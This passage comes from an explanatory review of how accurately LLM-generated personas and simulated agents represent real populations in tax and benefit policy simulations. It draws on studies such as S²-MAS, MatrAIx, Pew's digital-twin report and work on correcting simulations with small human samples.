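Because the traits come from separate totals, a persona may have an unrealistic combination of age and job, as Karten and colleagues acknowledge.

The simulated taxpayers' attitudes to tax mostly follow stereotypes about their jobs. The entrepreneur resents higher taxes, the teacher wants the wealthy to pay more, and the union worker distrusts tax cuts for corporations. Many real teachers and entrepreneurs disagree with these views. The long-running American General Social Survey asks people whether their income tax is too high, so real answers were available for at least some of the model-generated attitudes.

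Of the eleven personas printed in the paper, ten have a job and one is a retired school principal. None is unemployed, disabled or a full-time carer, although these are among the people to whom an equal repayment matters most.

### One model as taxpayer, judge and planner

In the version with the satisfaction penalty, one language model chooses the workers' hours, judges whether they are content and sets their taxes. If the model has a political leaning, that leaning can affect all three.

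Language models often have such political leanings. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that the models it tested generally favoured a larger welfare state and opposed liberal economic policy. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models trained on human feedback leaned left, while models without such training answered inconsistently. These findings don't prove that Llama-3.1-8B leans the same way when it plays a taxpayer. But a model that did could create a simulated teacher who wants redistribution, propose redistribution as the planner, and then rate the teacher as satisfied, so measured welfare would rise even if real teachers disliked the policy.

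This problem is smaller in the version without the penalty, because a formula determines utility and the model only chooses hours and taxes. The values in that version are mainly the researchers' own, expressed in the utility function and welfare weights.

Karten and colleagues tried other models, but they changed the model for every role in the simulation at once. Llama reached 90.0% of the maximum welfare, GPT-3.5 Turbo 97.8% and GPT-4o 98.2%. The researchers conclude that more advanced models are better at optimising. The workers may also have become better at choosing their hours, or easier to satisfy. Only a test that changes one role at a time could separate these explanations.

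*SimCity* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to run the households, firms, central bank and government of a growing city. The government sets income and sales taxes and decides whether to spend the revenue on public buildings, pay it out as a basic income or save it. Its task is to improve social welfare, but its main indicators are totals such as consumption, investment and GDP, which do not show who is gaining. Any weight the government gives to inequality therefore comes from the language model.

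Feng and colleagues found that the city reproduced well-known economic regularities, such as Engel's law, which holds that poorer households spend a larger share of their income on food. This is a useful check on whether the economy as a whole is coherent, but a model that was probably trained on text about Engel's law may reproduce it without behaving like poor households in other respects.

### S²-MAS and its 500 million households

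S²-MAS, from the University of Hong Kong, uses far more data. Li and colleagues built its 500 million household records from surveys. They sampled each household's financial traits jointly, given its age, income and total spending, so that the traits would be consistent with one another. They then matched the records to totals for household size and to some figures on debt, home ownership and financial assets.

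Researchers trained a small model on 2.9 million survey answers and household facts, rather than relying on what a general-purpose language model had already learned. On 240,458 held-out records, the small model was right 74.6% of the time, compared with 71.8% for a rule that gives everyone the most common answer to each question. General-purpose models did worse than the rule. GLM-5.3-Flash, the best of them on the full test, scored 68.9%.

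Accuracy is a misleading measure of representation, though. If 72% of people would say yes to a question, a simulated population in which everybody says yes is 72% accurate but leaves out everyone who would say no. Li and colleagues therefore also report a score that counts rare answers as heavily as common ones. On this measure, the trained model scored 38.4 out of 100 and GLM-5.3-Flash scored 38.0, both above the rule's 32.2.

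The trained model's accuracy depended on the household description it was given. In a test on 20,000 records, it was 74.4% accurate with the right person's description, 71.2% with none and 69.6% with someone else's.

Forecasting household spending was harder. In the study of China's 2018 tax cut, the model with the smallest average error predicted mean spending of 79,746 yuan, but the true figure was 99,301 yuan. The model's average error was only about 2% smaller than the error from assuming that each household's spending would stay the same.

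The language of the prompt also affected how the simulated households behaved. Li and colleagues took 207 household records and raised both the price of a large purchase and the credit limit by half. Average spending rose by 17,148 yuan when the descriptions and choices were in English and by 1,194 yuan when they were in Chinese. The underlying model was built mainly for English, which may explain the gap. The study's largest experiment, with 12 million households, used only English.

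That experiment was also simpler than its size suggests. Each household made one decision under each of two conditions, and a separate program calculated the next twelve months of payments. The households did not trade, work for one another or respond to a learning planner. The LLM Economist has far fewer people, but they keep adjusting their behavior as taxes change.

### MatrAIx and its 8.3 billion personas

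The MatrAIx website, *Simulate Before Reality*, advertises 8.3 billion persona agents, about one for every person alive. The agents are meant to test AI models and digital products, not public policy, but the project is an example of a very large persona collection.

Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MatrAIx*, describe each persona with up to 1,290 attributes, from age to interest in knitting. Most personas are synthetic. The program draws attributes one at a time, starting from how common a value is overall and adjusting for attributes already drawn:

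$$p(v) \;\propto\; \pi(v) \prod_a \frac{q_a(v)}{\pi(v)}$$

Here $\pi(v)$ is the overall share of people with value $v$, and $q_a(v)$ is the share among people with a related attribute $a$. Separate rules exclude impossible combinations. Suppose that 10% of people are out of work, but 20% of disabled people and 20% of lone parents are. The formula then puts 36% of disabled lone parents out of work. The real figure might be 25% or 60%, because the shares for disabled people and for lone parents don't determine the share for people who are both.

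The public release has about a million personas, of which 599,847 come from records of real people. Of these, 323,438 come from Wikipedia biographies and 113,120 from a survey of software developers, together 44% of the release. The General Social Survey, which samples ordinary Americans, contributes 63,532 personas, but each has at most 18 of the 1,290 attributes filled in.

The team chose the synthetic personas so that the release would roughly match world figures for age, region, gender and urban or rural residence. Matching totals this way can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose that 500,000 of the real records state a gender and 400,000 of them are men. To reach an even split, the team would add 350,000 synthetic women and 50,000 synthetic men. About 78% of the women would then be synthetic, compared with 11% of the men. A study of how men and women differ would largely be comparing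 synthetic personas with personas from real records.

The tests involved far fewer than 8.3 billion agents, because a record becomes an agent only when a language model acts it out, and the team ran 18,189 trials on eight tasks. In a separate test of 400 trials, agents behaved as described 91.5% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.8 both acted them out and judged them. That test covered style, such as the use of emoji, jargon or code comments, and nothing about money. In one setting, none of the five personas described as impolite was rude, which suggests that a model's training can override its persona.

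When three models acted out the same personas on one product page, the share choosing a paid plan ranged from 23.2% to 93.9%, depending on the model. The team warns that a cohort of personas "is not a probability sample" of a real population and that claims about people need checking with people. It also warns against using the same model as both the simulated user and the product under test, because the model may prefer its own output. The same concern applies to a tax simulator that uses one model for every role.

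### Why more personas do not make a population representative

A larger sample reduces only the error that comes from chance. If $n$ personas give independent answers, the expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the answers vary and $b$ is the bias, the error that remains however many personas the modeller adds. Suppose that 40% of real people support a tax reform but the language model makes half of all personas support it. With 100 personas, the result will typically be within about 5 points of 50%. With a million, it will be within about 0.05 points of 50%, and still 10 points from the truth.

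In the MatrAIx product test, the highest and lowest model figures were 71 percentage points apart, while the typical chance error with about 1,000 personas was at most 1.6 points. More personas would have made each model's figure more precise but would not have shown which was closest to real behaviour.

Large simulated populations can include rare groups that a simulation of 100 people can miss. A group that makes up 1% of the population would have about 5 million members in a simulation of 500 million, but whether they resemble the real group still depends on the records used to generate them. Li and colleagues note in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* that the real data are too fragmented to rebuild complete personas. The modeller therefore has to guess how some traits go together, and if the guess is wrong, the program repeats the error in every persona it produces.

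## How accurately language models represent different groups

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has tested whether AI could replace human survey respondents. It used digital twins, which are language models that each answer as one real person after receiving a profile of that person. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the twins estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The results also changed with the AI model. The twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal, according to the report's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*.

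Most of this research is about opinions, while a tax simulator mainly has to model behaviour. But opinions can also affect a simulation directly. In the LLM Economist, for example, dissatisfaction with the tax system can halve a persona's utility.

### How a correct average can hide other errors

A simulated population can have the wrong average, too little variety within each group, exaggerated gaps between groups, or the wrong response to a change in policy. Getting the average right doesn't prevent the other three errors. For example, if researchers ask three low earners and three high earners what the top rate of income tax should be, and then ask six personas simulated by a language model, the two sets of answers could have the same average even if the gap between low and high earners is too large among the personas.

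| | Real answers | Simulated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low earners | 40%, 50%, 60% | 60%, 60%, 60% |
| High earners | 30%, 40%, 50% | 30%, 30%, 30% |
| Overall average | 45% | 45% |
| Share who want at least 50% | Half | Half |
| Gap between the groups' averages | 10 points | 30 points |

The simulation triples the gap between the groups and removes all disagreement within them, which a pollster who checked only the overall figures would miss. In reality, one in three high earners wants a rate of at least 50%, and one in three low earners wants a rate below that.

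Checking how much the answers vary overall wouldn't reveal the problem either. Statisticians measure this by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, which has two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance within groups} + \text{variance between groups}$$

The total variance of the real answers is about 92, of which about 67 comes from differences within groups and 25 from differences between groups. In the simulated answers, the total is 225, all of it between groups. The simulated population therefore looks more diverse than the real one, even though everybody in a group gives the same answer.

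Suppose the government raises the top rate from 40% to 50%. High earners then keep 50p of each extra pound instead of 60p, a drop of about 17%. If the real elasticity of taxable income is 0.25, every £100 taxed at the top rate falls to about £96, and the revenue from it rises from £40 to about £48. If the simulated high earners behave as though the elasticity were 1, the £100 falls to about £83 and the revenue rises only to about £42. No one could detect this error from the answers to the survey question.

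### Averages for everyone and for each group

In an early study from 2023, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 answer American election surveys as if it were each of the real participants. Its choices of presidential candidate correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with the participants' own, according to the online review *AI-generated survey data*. This was encouraging, but the descriptions given to the model included each person's party and ideology, which largely determine how Americans vote.

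Models find questions without such an obvious clue harder. Verasight, a survey company with a commercial interest in human respondents, tried to build the strongest synthetic poll it could. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that the best version came within about 2 points of the human answers on two questions that pollsters often ask, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent ones. The model's training data probably included many published results for the familiar questions. Governments usually want to know about proposals that nobody has polled yet, so the larger errors are the relevant ones for policy design.

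Errors for particular groups can be larger. Morris and Leff's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, also for Verasight, compared the answers of 2,000 American adults with those of a matching synthetic sample, using questions from outside researchers. The overall error was within 4 points, but the errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30. The overall error can be smaller because subgroup errors in opposite directions cancel out and small groups have little effect on the total. If a model overstates support by 30 points in a group that makes up a tenth of the population and is accurate for everyone else, the overall figure is only 3 points too high.

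*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada on health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. For example, if 50% of all respondents support a proposal but 60% of unemployed respondents do, using the overall average for the unemployed gives an error of 10 points. If a model told to answer as an unemployed person puts support at 75%, its error is 15 points.

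This comparison is demanding because the average comes from people who answered the same question, and a ministry without a survey would not have that average. Still, researchers use personas to learn how groups differ, and on this evidence the differences the models predicted reduced accuracy overall. In the S²-MAS tests, general-purpose models were also less accurate than a rule that predicted the most common answer for everyone.

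Ratto also found the models less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Surveys often miss many of the same people. A simulator that takes its people from a survey and their behaviour from a language model could therefore include too few poor households and misjudge how the ones it does include would react.

### Too little variety within a group

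*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) explains why models might make the members of a group too similar, an effect it calls flattening. Training rewards a model for predicting the most likely words, which discourages unusual answers.

Wang and colleagues also describe a separate problem, misportrayal. Training text rarely records who wrote it, so a model asked to answer as a blind person draws on what sighted people write about blindness as well as on what blind people write. They compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities and found evidence of both problems. Changing the prompts and settings reduced the problems but did not remove them.

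In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), the political researcher Claudio Novelli says that models imitate average behaviour well but reproduce outliers badly, and that outliers matter in politics because they influence other people. The Pew Research Center, summarising earlier studies, likewise says that AI estimates understate how much the public disagrees.

Flattening, where a model gives every persona in a group the group's most likely decision, can make a policy simulator's estimate of the cost of a benefit wrong. Suppose 60% of 1,000 eligible people would claim a payment of £500. In the flattened simulation, all 1,000 claim, and the estimated cost is £500,000 instead of £300,000. The simulation also shows nobody missing out, when 400 people would.

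Variety includes the ways in which people combine opinions. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitudes. The personas' attitudes went together much more tightly than real people's. One of the measures was the share of all variation that a single dimension, such as left versus right, can account for. If every pair of $k$ questions has the same correlation $\rho$, that share is

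$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}$$

With 52 questions, a correlation of 0.1 gives a share of 12%, and a correlation of 0.4 gives 41%.

Suppose half of a population wants higher child benefits and half wants a wealth tax. If the two opinions are unrelated, 25% of people want both, compared with 40% if the opinions correlate at 0.6. A simulator that overstates the correlation can therefore estimate support for each policy correctly but overestimate how many people want both.

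Giving a model much more information about each person has not solved the problem. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people with their digital twins in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was about 0.2, so the twins' answers accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people. *Digital twins, synthetic data, and how to not fool yourself*, a summary of this research by the consultancy PSB Insights, notes that the twins preserved general population patterns and rough rankings.

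The low correlation is a smaller problem for policy simulation than for predicting individuals, because a tax model has to predict how many nurses will work fewer hours, not which ones. But the model still needs the right spread of behaviour among nurses, and twins that all answer like the typical nurse cannot provide that.

### Gaps between groups that are too wide or too narrow

Pew found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups. *Necessary for What?* (2026) audited models prompted with survey panelists' details and found that they understated differences between groups. Ratto found both errors, depending on the topic, and found that the models rarely identified which groups differed most.

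One mechanism could produce both errors. Suppose a model overstates how common the majority answer is in each group by squaring the odds. If $p$ is the real share who say yes, the simulated share is

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

If 45% of one group and 55% of another say yes, the model gives about 40% and 60%, which doubles the gap from 10 points to 20. If the real shares are 80% and 95%, the model gives 94% and nearly 100%, which shrinks the gap from 15 points to about 6. Overstating each group's majority answer therefore exaggerates differences between groups on divisive questions and understates them on questions where most people agree. It also makes some answers look almost universal, as Pew observed.

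Squaring the odds can't be the whole explanation, because it never changes which group is more in favour. In *Necessary for What?*, the models sometimes reversed the difference in attitudes between groups. They were least accurate about attitudes when the groups differed in religion or ethnic origin. A model that reverses a difference must represent the group itself incorrectly, and stereotypes in its training text are a likely source of the error.

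The two studies also seem to disagree about how well models reproduce people's circumstances, as opposed to their attitudes. *Necessary for What?* found that models kept the differences in circumstances, while Ratto found that on specific questions they erased differences in access to services and other lived experience. Home ownership may be easy to guess from the age and income in a prompt, but whether someone can get a doctor's appointment is harder to guess and may matter more for policy. A simulator that gives everyone equal access to services would miss the people who can't reach the office where they must apply for a new benefit.

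A simulation can mislead a planner by exaggerating differences between groups or by erasing them. If it exaggerates how much old and young people disagree about pensions, the planner may conclude that any reform has to favour one generation at the other's expense. If it erases a real difference between disabled and non-disabled workers, the planner has no reason to treat the two groups differently.

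### How researchers generate the personas

The same model can give different results depending on how researchers write its personas. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, the 2025 paper discussed earlier, compared personas ranging from census-style facts to full descriptions written by a language model. Its simulated American elections erred in favour of the Democrats, and the errors grew as the model wrote more of each persona. The invented details also made the personas' answers to general opinion questions more progressive.

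This result is easy to overlook because a longer description looks more like a real person. The census facts limit who the persona can be, but the model fills in the rest with details it associates with that kind of person. If it tends to give teachers and nurses progressive hobbies and beliefs, it will then use those details to predict how they vote.

Adding real details has its own risk. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) describes tests that change only one demographic field in a prompt. The models' answers changed in response to every field, including in ways that the human data did not support. If a simulator includes ethnicity in its personas and predicts that one group would work much less after a tax rise, the modeller needs to know whether real people of that ethnicity behave differently or whether the word itself changed the model's answers.

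*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out that even when a modeller matches personas to the population's age, sex and region, estimates remain biased if the personas in each demographic group answer differently from their real counterparts. For example, women over 65 in one region could make up 4% of both the simulated and real populations, but the simulated women might still respond differently to a higher pension.

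Getting the same result twice does not show that it is right. Steffen Jahn and colleagues repeated a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves, using human samples and 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break reports in *Consistently Wrong* (2026) that, across 11,648 observations and 123 survey variables, the synthetic samples could become good at reproducing their own results without becoming equally good at reproducing the human results.

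The simulated respondents were generated in one batch from a single prompt, one after another, or by first creating a diverse set of personas and then expanding it. A sensible precaution for policy work is to run the simulation with more than one of these methods and see whether the recommended policy changes.

### Other countries and languages

Most of these tests use American surveys, where models should do best because they were trained on so much American text. Earlier research gave reason to expect worse results elsewhere. *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) compared five OpenAI models with national survey data from around the world. Without instructions about a country, all five gave answers closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the newer models which country to represent improved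 the match for 71% to 81% of countries and territories, but not for the rest.

Newer models still have these problems. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models from two families on the General Social Survey and on the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. It compared the models with simpler statistical methods fitted to human answers. The main failures appeared in both surveys and in all four models, so they can't be explained by the American questions or by one company's training.

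The problem also affects simulated economic behaviour, since the simulated Chinese households described earlier reacted very differently to English and Chinese prompts. But cultural distance from the West does not explain every error. Most of the countries where the best model in *PoliticalSim* picked the wrong winner were Western, and one of the two where it picked the right winner was Japan.

National averages can also hide inaccuracies about groups within a country. A model could reproduce Nepal's average answers to a values survey and still misrepresent farmers who speak a minority language and rarely appear in online text. Testing whether a simulator represents those farmers requires survey answers from them.

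### Predicting the effect of a change

The best evidence that language models are accurate comes from survey experiments, in which researchers show people different messages and compare their answers. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate Americans in 70 such experiments, which had involved about 105,000 people and measured 476 effects. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments that could not have been in the model's training data because they were still unpublished when it was trained.

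The high correlation shows that a model can be useful for comparing average effects even if it represents individuals badly. But correlation depends on the order and relative sizes of the effects, so it can be high even when the model overestimates all of them. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* notes that models tend to overestimate experimental effects.

Suppose three messages raise support for a carbon tax by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and a model predicts increases of 4, 8 and 12. The predictions correlate perfectly with the real effects, so a campaign using the model would pick the right message. But if support starts at 40%, the model predicts that this message will raise it to 52%, a majority, when it would actually reach 43%.

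A tax planner needs to know how strongly people respond to a tax, as well as in which direction. In the earlier four-person example, raising the elasticity from 0.25 to 1 cut the best flat tax from 70% to 37%. If a language model got the direction right but overestimated the response fourfold, the planner would recommend about half the correct rate and a much smaller payment to each person.

A survey experiment also measures what people say a few minutes after reading something, whereas a tax reform changes what they earn over months or years while employers, prices and other people adjust. There is less evidence on such economic responses, and it is less favourable. At least one of the two language models that gave conflicting predictions about whether China's 2018 tax cut would raise spending was wrong, and the agents in the simulated Nepalese town spent far less of a cash payment than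 real households typically do.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* lists excessive rationality among the twins' distortions. This is a particular concern when simulating taxes and benefits, because many people don't know their marginal tax rate or which benefits they could claim. A persona that understands the rules perfectly would respond to small changes that real people never notice and claim benefits that real people miss. The error would probably be largest for people who find official forms hardest.

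Testing a language model on past reforms is difficult because its training data may include the results. In 2021, the United States temporarily expanded its Child Tax Credit and paid much of it monthly. Most studies of the monthly payments found little effect on parents' employment. A model's prediction of little effect could reflect an accurate representation of how parents respond, or it could repeat the findings of those studies.

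A stricter test would use a reform whose effects became known only after the model's training ended. The modeller would record the predicted changes in each group's income, hours worked and take-up in advance, then compare them with survey and administrative data. If employment fell by 1% overall, the model should predict both that total and whether the fall occurred among lone parents, second earners or people close to retirement.

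Such tests will become harder if synthetic answers mix with human ones. *Plausible but Not Valid* warns that people may publish AI-generated responses as equivalent to human survey responses, and that future models may then train on them. Researchers who test a model against these mixed data would partly be comparing it with the output of earlier models.

### Where synthetic respondents are useful

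Companies have found synthetic respondents useful for ranking products. In a study by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, language models wrote reactions to personal-care products, and a program converted the text into ratings. The researchers compared these ratings with 9,300 human responses from 57 consumer surveys. The method reached about 90% of human survey reliability, according to *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026). For example, if two human panels' ratings correlate at 0.8, the synthetic ratings would correlate with a human panel's at about 0.72.

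The method is accurate enough to drop the weakest of ten product ideas before paying for a human panel. But people in the study rated hypothetical purchases, so it does not show that the method can predict what they buy. Mistakes also do more harm in tax and benefit policy than in product research, where picking the second-best toothpaste loses a company some sales. A government that misjudges a benefit can leave families unable to pay the rent.

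Novelli and colleagues suggest that political parties ask what a simulated focus group is for, how serious a mistake would be and how closely the personas resemble real voters. They accept simulated groups for internal brainstorming but not for deciding whether to enter an alliance, and they advise against using them to learn how people make sense of politics. The Living Library's *AI Simulations of Audience Attitudes and Policy Preferences* presents a literature review that similarly advises using AI to improve research design and keeping human samples as the standard for the data.

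For economic policy, current evidence supports using personas to look for confusing questions in a draft survey, compare explanations of a reform, or suggest reactions that a modeller had not considered. For example, a language model answering as a single father might generate the objection that a new childcare subsidy is paid a month after the nursery's bill arrives. The ministry could then survey real parents to find out how many would be unable to pay the bill in the meantime.

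## Methods that make simulated groups more accurate

Researchers have tried to make simulated people more like real ones by giving a language model more information about each person, training it on how real groups answered surveys, correcting its estimates with a small human sample, and fitting its behaviour to what people did in the past. All these methods need data from real people, so the groups that surveys miss tend to gain least from them.

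### Agents built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built agents to simulate 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke to each person for about two hours, asking for their life story and their views on social issues. Participants also answered the General Social Survey, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. To simulate each person, the researchers put the interview transcript, the survey answers or both into a language model's prompt, leaving out the answers the model had to predict.

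The repeat survey provides a realistic ceiling, because people don't always give the same answer twice.

| Basis for predicting a person's answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

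Personas built from demographic facts, the usual method, were hardly more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Using interviews and surveys together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of those personas and the consistency of people's own answers. It also reduced flattening, raising the spread of simulated answers from 70% to 87% of the human spread.

The difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted education groups shrank from 6.9 points to 2.7. However, only 2.3% of the participants had not finished high school, compared with a target of 10.6%, so the result for that group is based on about 24 people.

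The method did not make the agents more accurate in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, their choices differed from the participants' by an average of 0.27 when the agents were given demographic facts and 0.29 when they were given interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28. A tax simulator depends on how people behave when money is at stake, and on this evidence a two-hour interview doesn't improve predictions of that behavior.

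Later tests were less encouraging, even about opinions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, the 19-study comparison discussed in the previous section, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built each twin from a person's answers to over 500 questions. They scored answers by how close they were to the person's own, so a 6 where the person had said 5 on a seven-point scale earned 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, personas with only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, and a model with no information about the person averaged 0.734. The extra answers did help to rank people, raising the correlation with real answers from 0.145 to 0.197. But the twins estimated people's average opinions about as accurately as a survey of ten people.

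Low average error can therefore be misleading. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested models on personality questionnaires and found that many stayed close to generic expectations about how people usually score.

The two larger studies probably disagree partly because they asked different questions. In Park and colleagues' study, the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of the scored survey questions and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about topics such as hiring by algorithm, where a person's earlier answers may reveal little. If so, agents used to test a childcare subsidy would need to be built from interviews about childcare.

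Interviews are also expensive. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of tests, or about $63,000 in all. Governments could instead use household panels, which question the same people every year. Kinzinger and Hartmann (*Synthetic Personalities*, 2026) built simulated twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel and tested them on 183 held-back questions. The most accurate version scored 78.8% for closeness. The highest correlation between twins and people, 0.59, came from a version that used a different language model. Twins given a list of a person's past answers were more accurate than twins given a prose summary of them.

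The correlation is three times as high as the one Peng and colleagues found, but the test was easier in one respect, because the questions came from the same panel as the information about each person. Researchers also cannot use a panel to create twins of people who never joined it.

### Training on survey answers from each group

Instead of describing people more fully, researchers can change the model itself. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, collected 70,000 sets of results, each showing how one group of Americans had answered one survey question. They trained models to predict the whole spread of answers, not just the most common one. For each group and question, training reduces

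$$D = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{\hat p(a)}$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of the group that gave answer $a$ and $\hat p(a)$ is the share the model predicts. Suppose 60% of renters support a policy and 40% oppose it. A prediction of 70% and 30% gives a $D$ of 0.02, while a prediction of 95% and 5% gives 0.56. The penalty is heavy when the model almost rules out an answer that many people gave, so training pushes directly against flattening.

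On topics not in the training data, this training reduced the mismatch between predicted and real answers by 32% to 46% compared with the best alternative. One of the trained models improved for all 22 groups tested, closing 38% to 54% of the gap to the closest match that sampling error allows. It also improved for groups not in the training data, such as people under 30. Suh and colleagues think the gains were so even because they had given every group the same number of training examples. Training on raw survey records would use far more examples from the majority.

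About half of the gap remained, and Suh and colleagues estimate that even 25 times as much data would not close it. They also leave open whether the method works for opinions that change over time or for combinations of traits, such as being both disabled and a lone parent.

Training works best when the model also has detailed information about individuals. When Park and colleagues trained a model on other participants' answers to the survey questions, it reached 75.2% accuracy with interviews and surveys but 62.2% with demographic facts. This training also requires human answers to the question being studied, which a ministry would not have for a new proposal.

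Newer methods may need fewer human answers. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports that teaching a model how answers differ from group to group cut the amount of real data required by 53% to 69%.

### Correcting an estimate with a small human sample

A modeller can also leave the agents as they are and measure how wrong they are. Suppose that 70% of 10,000 simulated people support a reform. The modeller asks 200 randomly chosen real people, and 52% support it. When the modeller simulates the same 200 people, 66% do. The simulation is 14 points too high for them, so the modeller takes 14 points off the overall figure:

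$$0.70 + (0.52 - 0.66) = 0.56$$

The calculation can also start from the human answer, as $0.52 + (0.70 - 0.66)$. The simulation then contributes only the 4 points in brackets, which allow for the chance that the 200 people happen to be less favourable than the population. The corrected figure can also be wrong if the 200 aren't a random sample, for instance because poorer people refused to take part.

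The correction is more precise when the simulation's error varies less from person to person. If the differences between real and simulated answers have a standard deviation of 0.45, the typical error of the correction is $0.45/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.03. Sampling only 10,000 agents adds almost nothing to this error. The 200 human answers alone would have a typical error of about 0.035, so the simulation improves precision about as much as adding roughly 40 respondents would.

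Even this modest gain requires very accurate agents. A standard deviation of 0.45 implies a correlation of about 0.57 between people's answers and those of their simulated counterparts. With the correlation of 0.2 that Peng and colleagues found, the standard deviation would be about 0.62 and the typical error about 0.044, so the modeller would do better to ignore the simulation.

Statisticians avoid this problem by giving the simulation a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

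$$\text{estimate} = \lambda\,S_{\text{all}} + (H - \lambda\,S_{\text{sample}})$$

$H$ is the human average, and $S_{\text{all}}$ and $S_{\text{sample}}$ are the simulated averages for everyone and for the people in the human sample. With a correlation of 0.2, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.2 and the estimate is 0.53, close to the human average. The 200 respondents then give about as much precision as 208 would without the simulation.

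*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested such corrections on American surveys about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Without correction, four ways of simulating the answers gave average errors of 35% to 86%. With 100 human answers and the best $\lambda$, the errors fell to between 3% and 5%. But the best $\lambda$ was only 0.05 to 0.3, so the corrected estimates came mostly from the 100 people. On average, adding the simulation helped as much as surveying 1 to 7 more people. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, the estimates were less precise than those from the human answers alone.

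Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, asked whether LLM digital twins could make up for the missing participants in a study that had recruited only 90% of the people it needed. At best, a simulation whose correlation with human responses is $\rho$ reduces the variance of an estimate by a share $\rho^2$, so making up for the missing 10% takes a $\rho$ of at least $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.32. Across 12 behavioural experiments, the highest correlation was 0.26 and the median was 0.03, so the twins could not replace a tenth of the sample in any of them.

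In one of these experiments, the twins reproduced the average effect of rewording a problem fairly well, but their answers contained almost no information about which people would differ from the average. This matters less to a modeller who only wants a rough average and has no human data, though that modeller also can't check whether the average is right.

### Why small groups gain least

If 20 of the 200 respondents are disabled, a separate correction for them has a typical error of $0.45/\sqrt{20}$, or about 10 percentage points. If their corrected support is 56%, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 36% to 76%. Matching the precision of the overall estimate would take 200 disabled respondents, so the survey would have to oversample them.

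Applying the overall correction to everyone avoids the large random error but assumes that the simulation is equally wrong about every group. If the agents were already right about disabled people, taking 14 points off would create an error of 14 points. Krsteski and colleagues saw a milder case in the diet survey, where a single correction reduced the error for six of the seven groups they reported but raised it from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

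A compromise is to average the two corrections, giving the group's own correction the weight

$$\frac{v^2}{v^2 + s^2}$$

where $v$ is how much the true corrections typically vary between groups and $s$ is the typical error of the group's own correction. If $v$ is 0.05 and $s$ is 0.10, the weight is 0.2. Four-fifths of the correction for disabled people would then come from the overall sample. This is a sensible way to reduce the expected error, but a reader who sees a separate figure for disabled people may not realise how little of it comes from them.

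The correction changes only the reported number, so the agents stay biased. A planner that compares thousands of tax schedules can't survey 200 people about each one, so the method is better suited to checking a few final candidates. Surveys also record what people say about a tax, so a modeller who wants to predict how people will react to it needs data on behaviour.

### Fitting behaviour to experiments and past events

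Experiments are one source of such data. *Beyond the Mean* reports that Kolluri and colleagues trained two models on 2.9 million responses from social science experiments, reducing prediction error on new experiments by 26% to 30% compared with GPT-4o. Kinzinger and Hartmann report an improvement of 12% to 13% in how well the spread of answers matched. However, most such experiments record people's answers to questions and provide little evidence of how people change their working hours after a tax rise.

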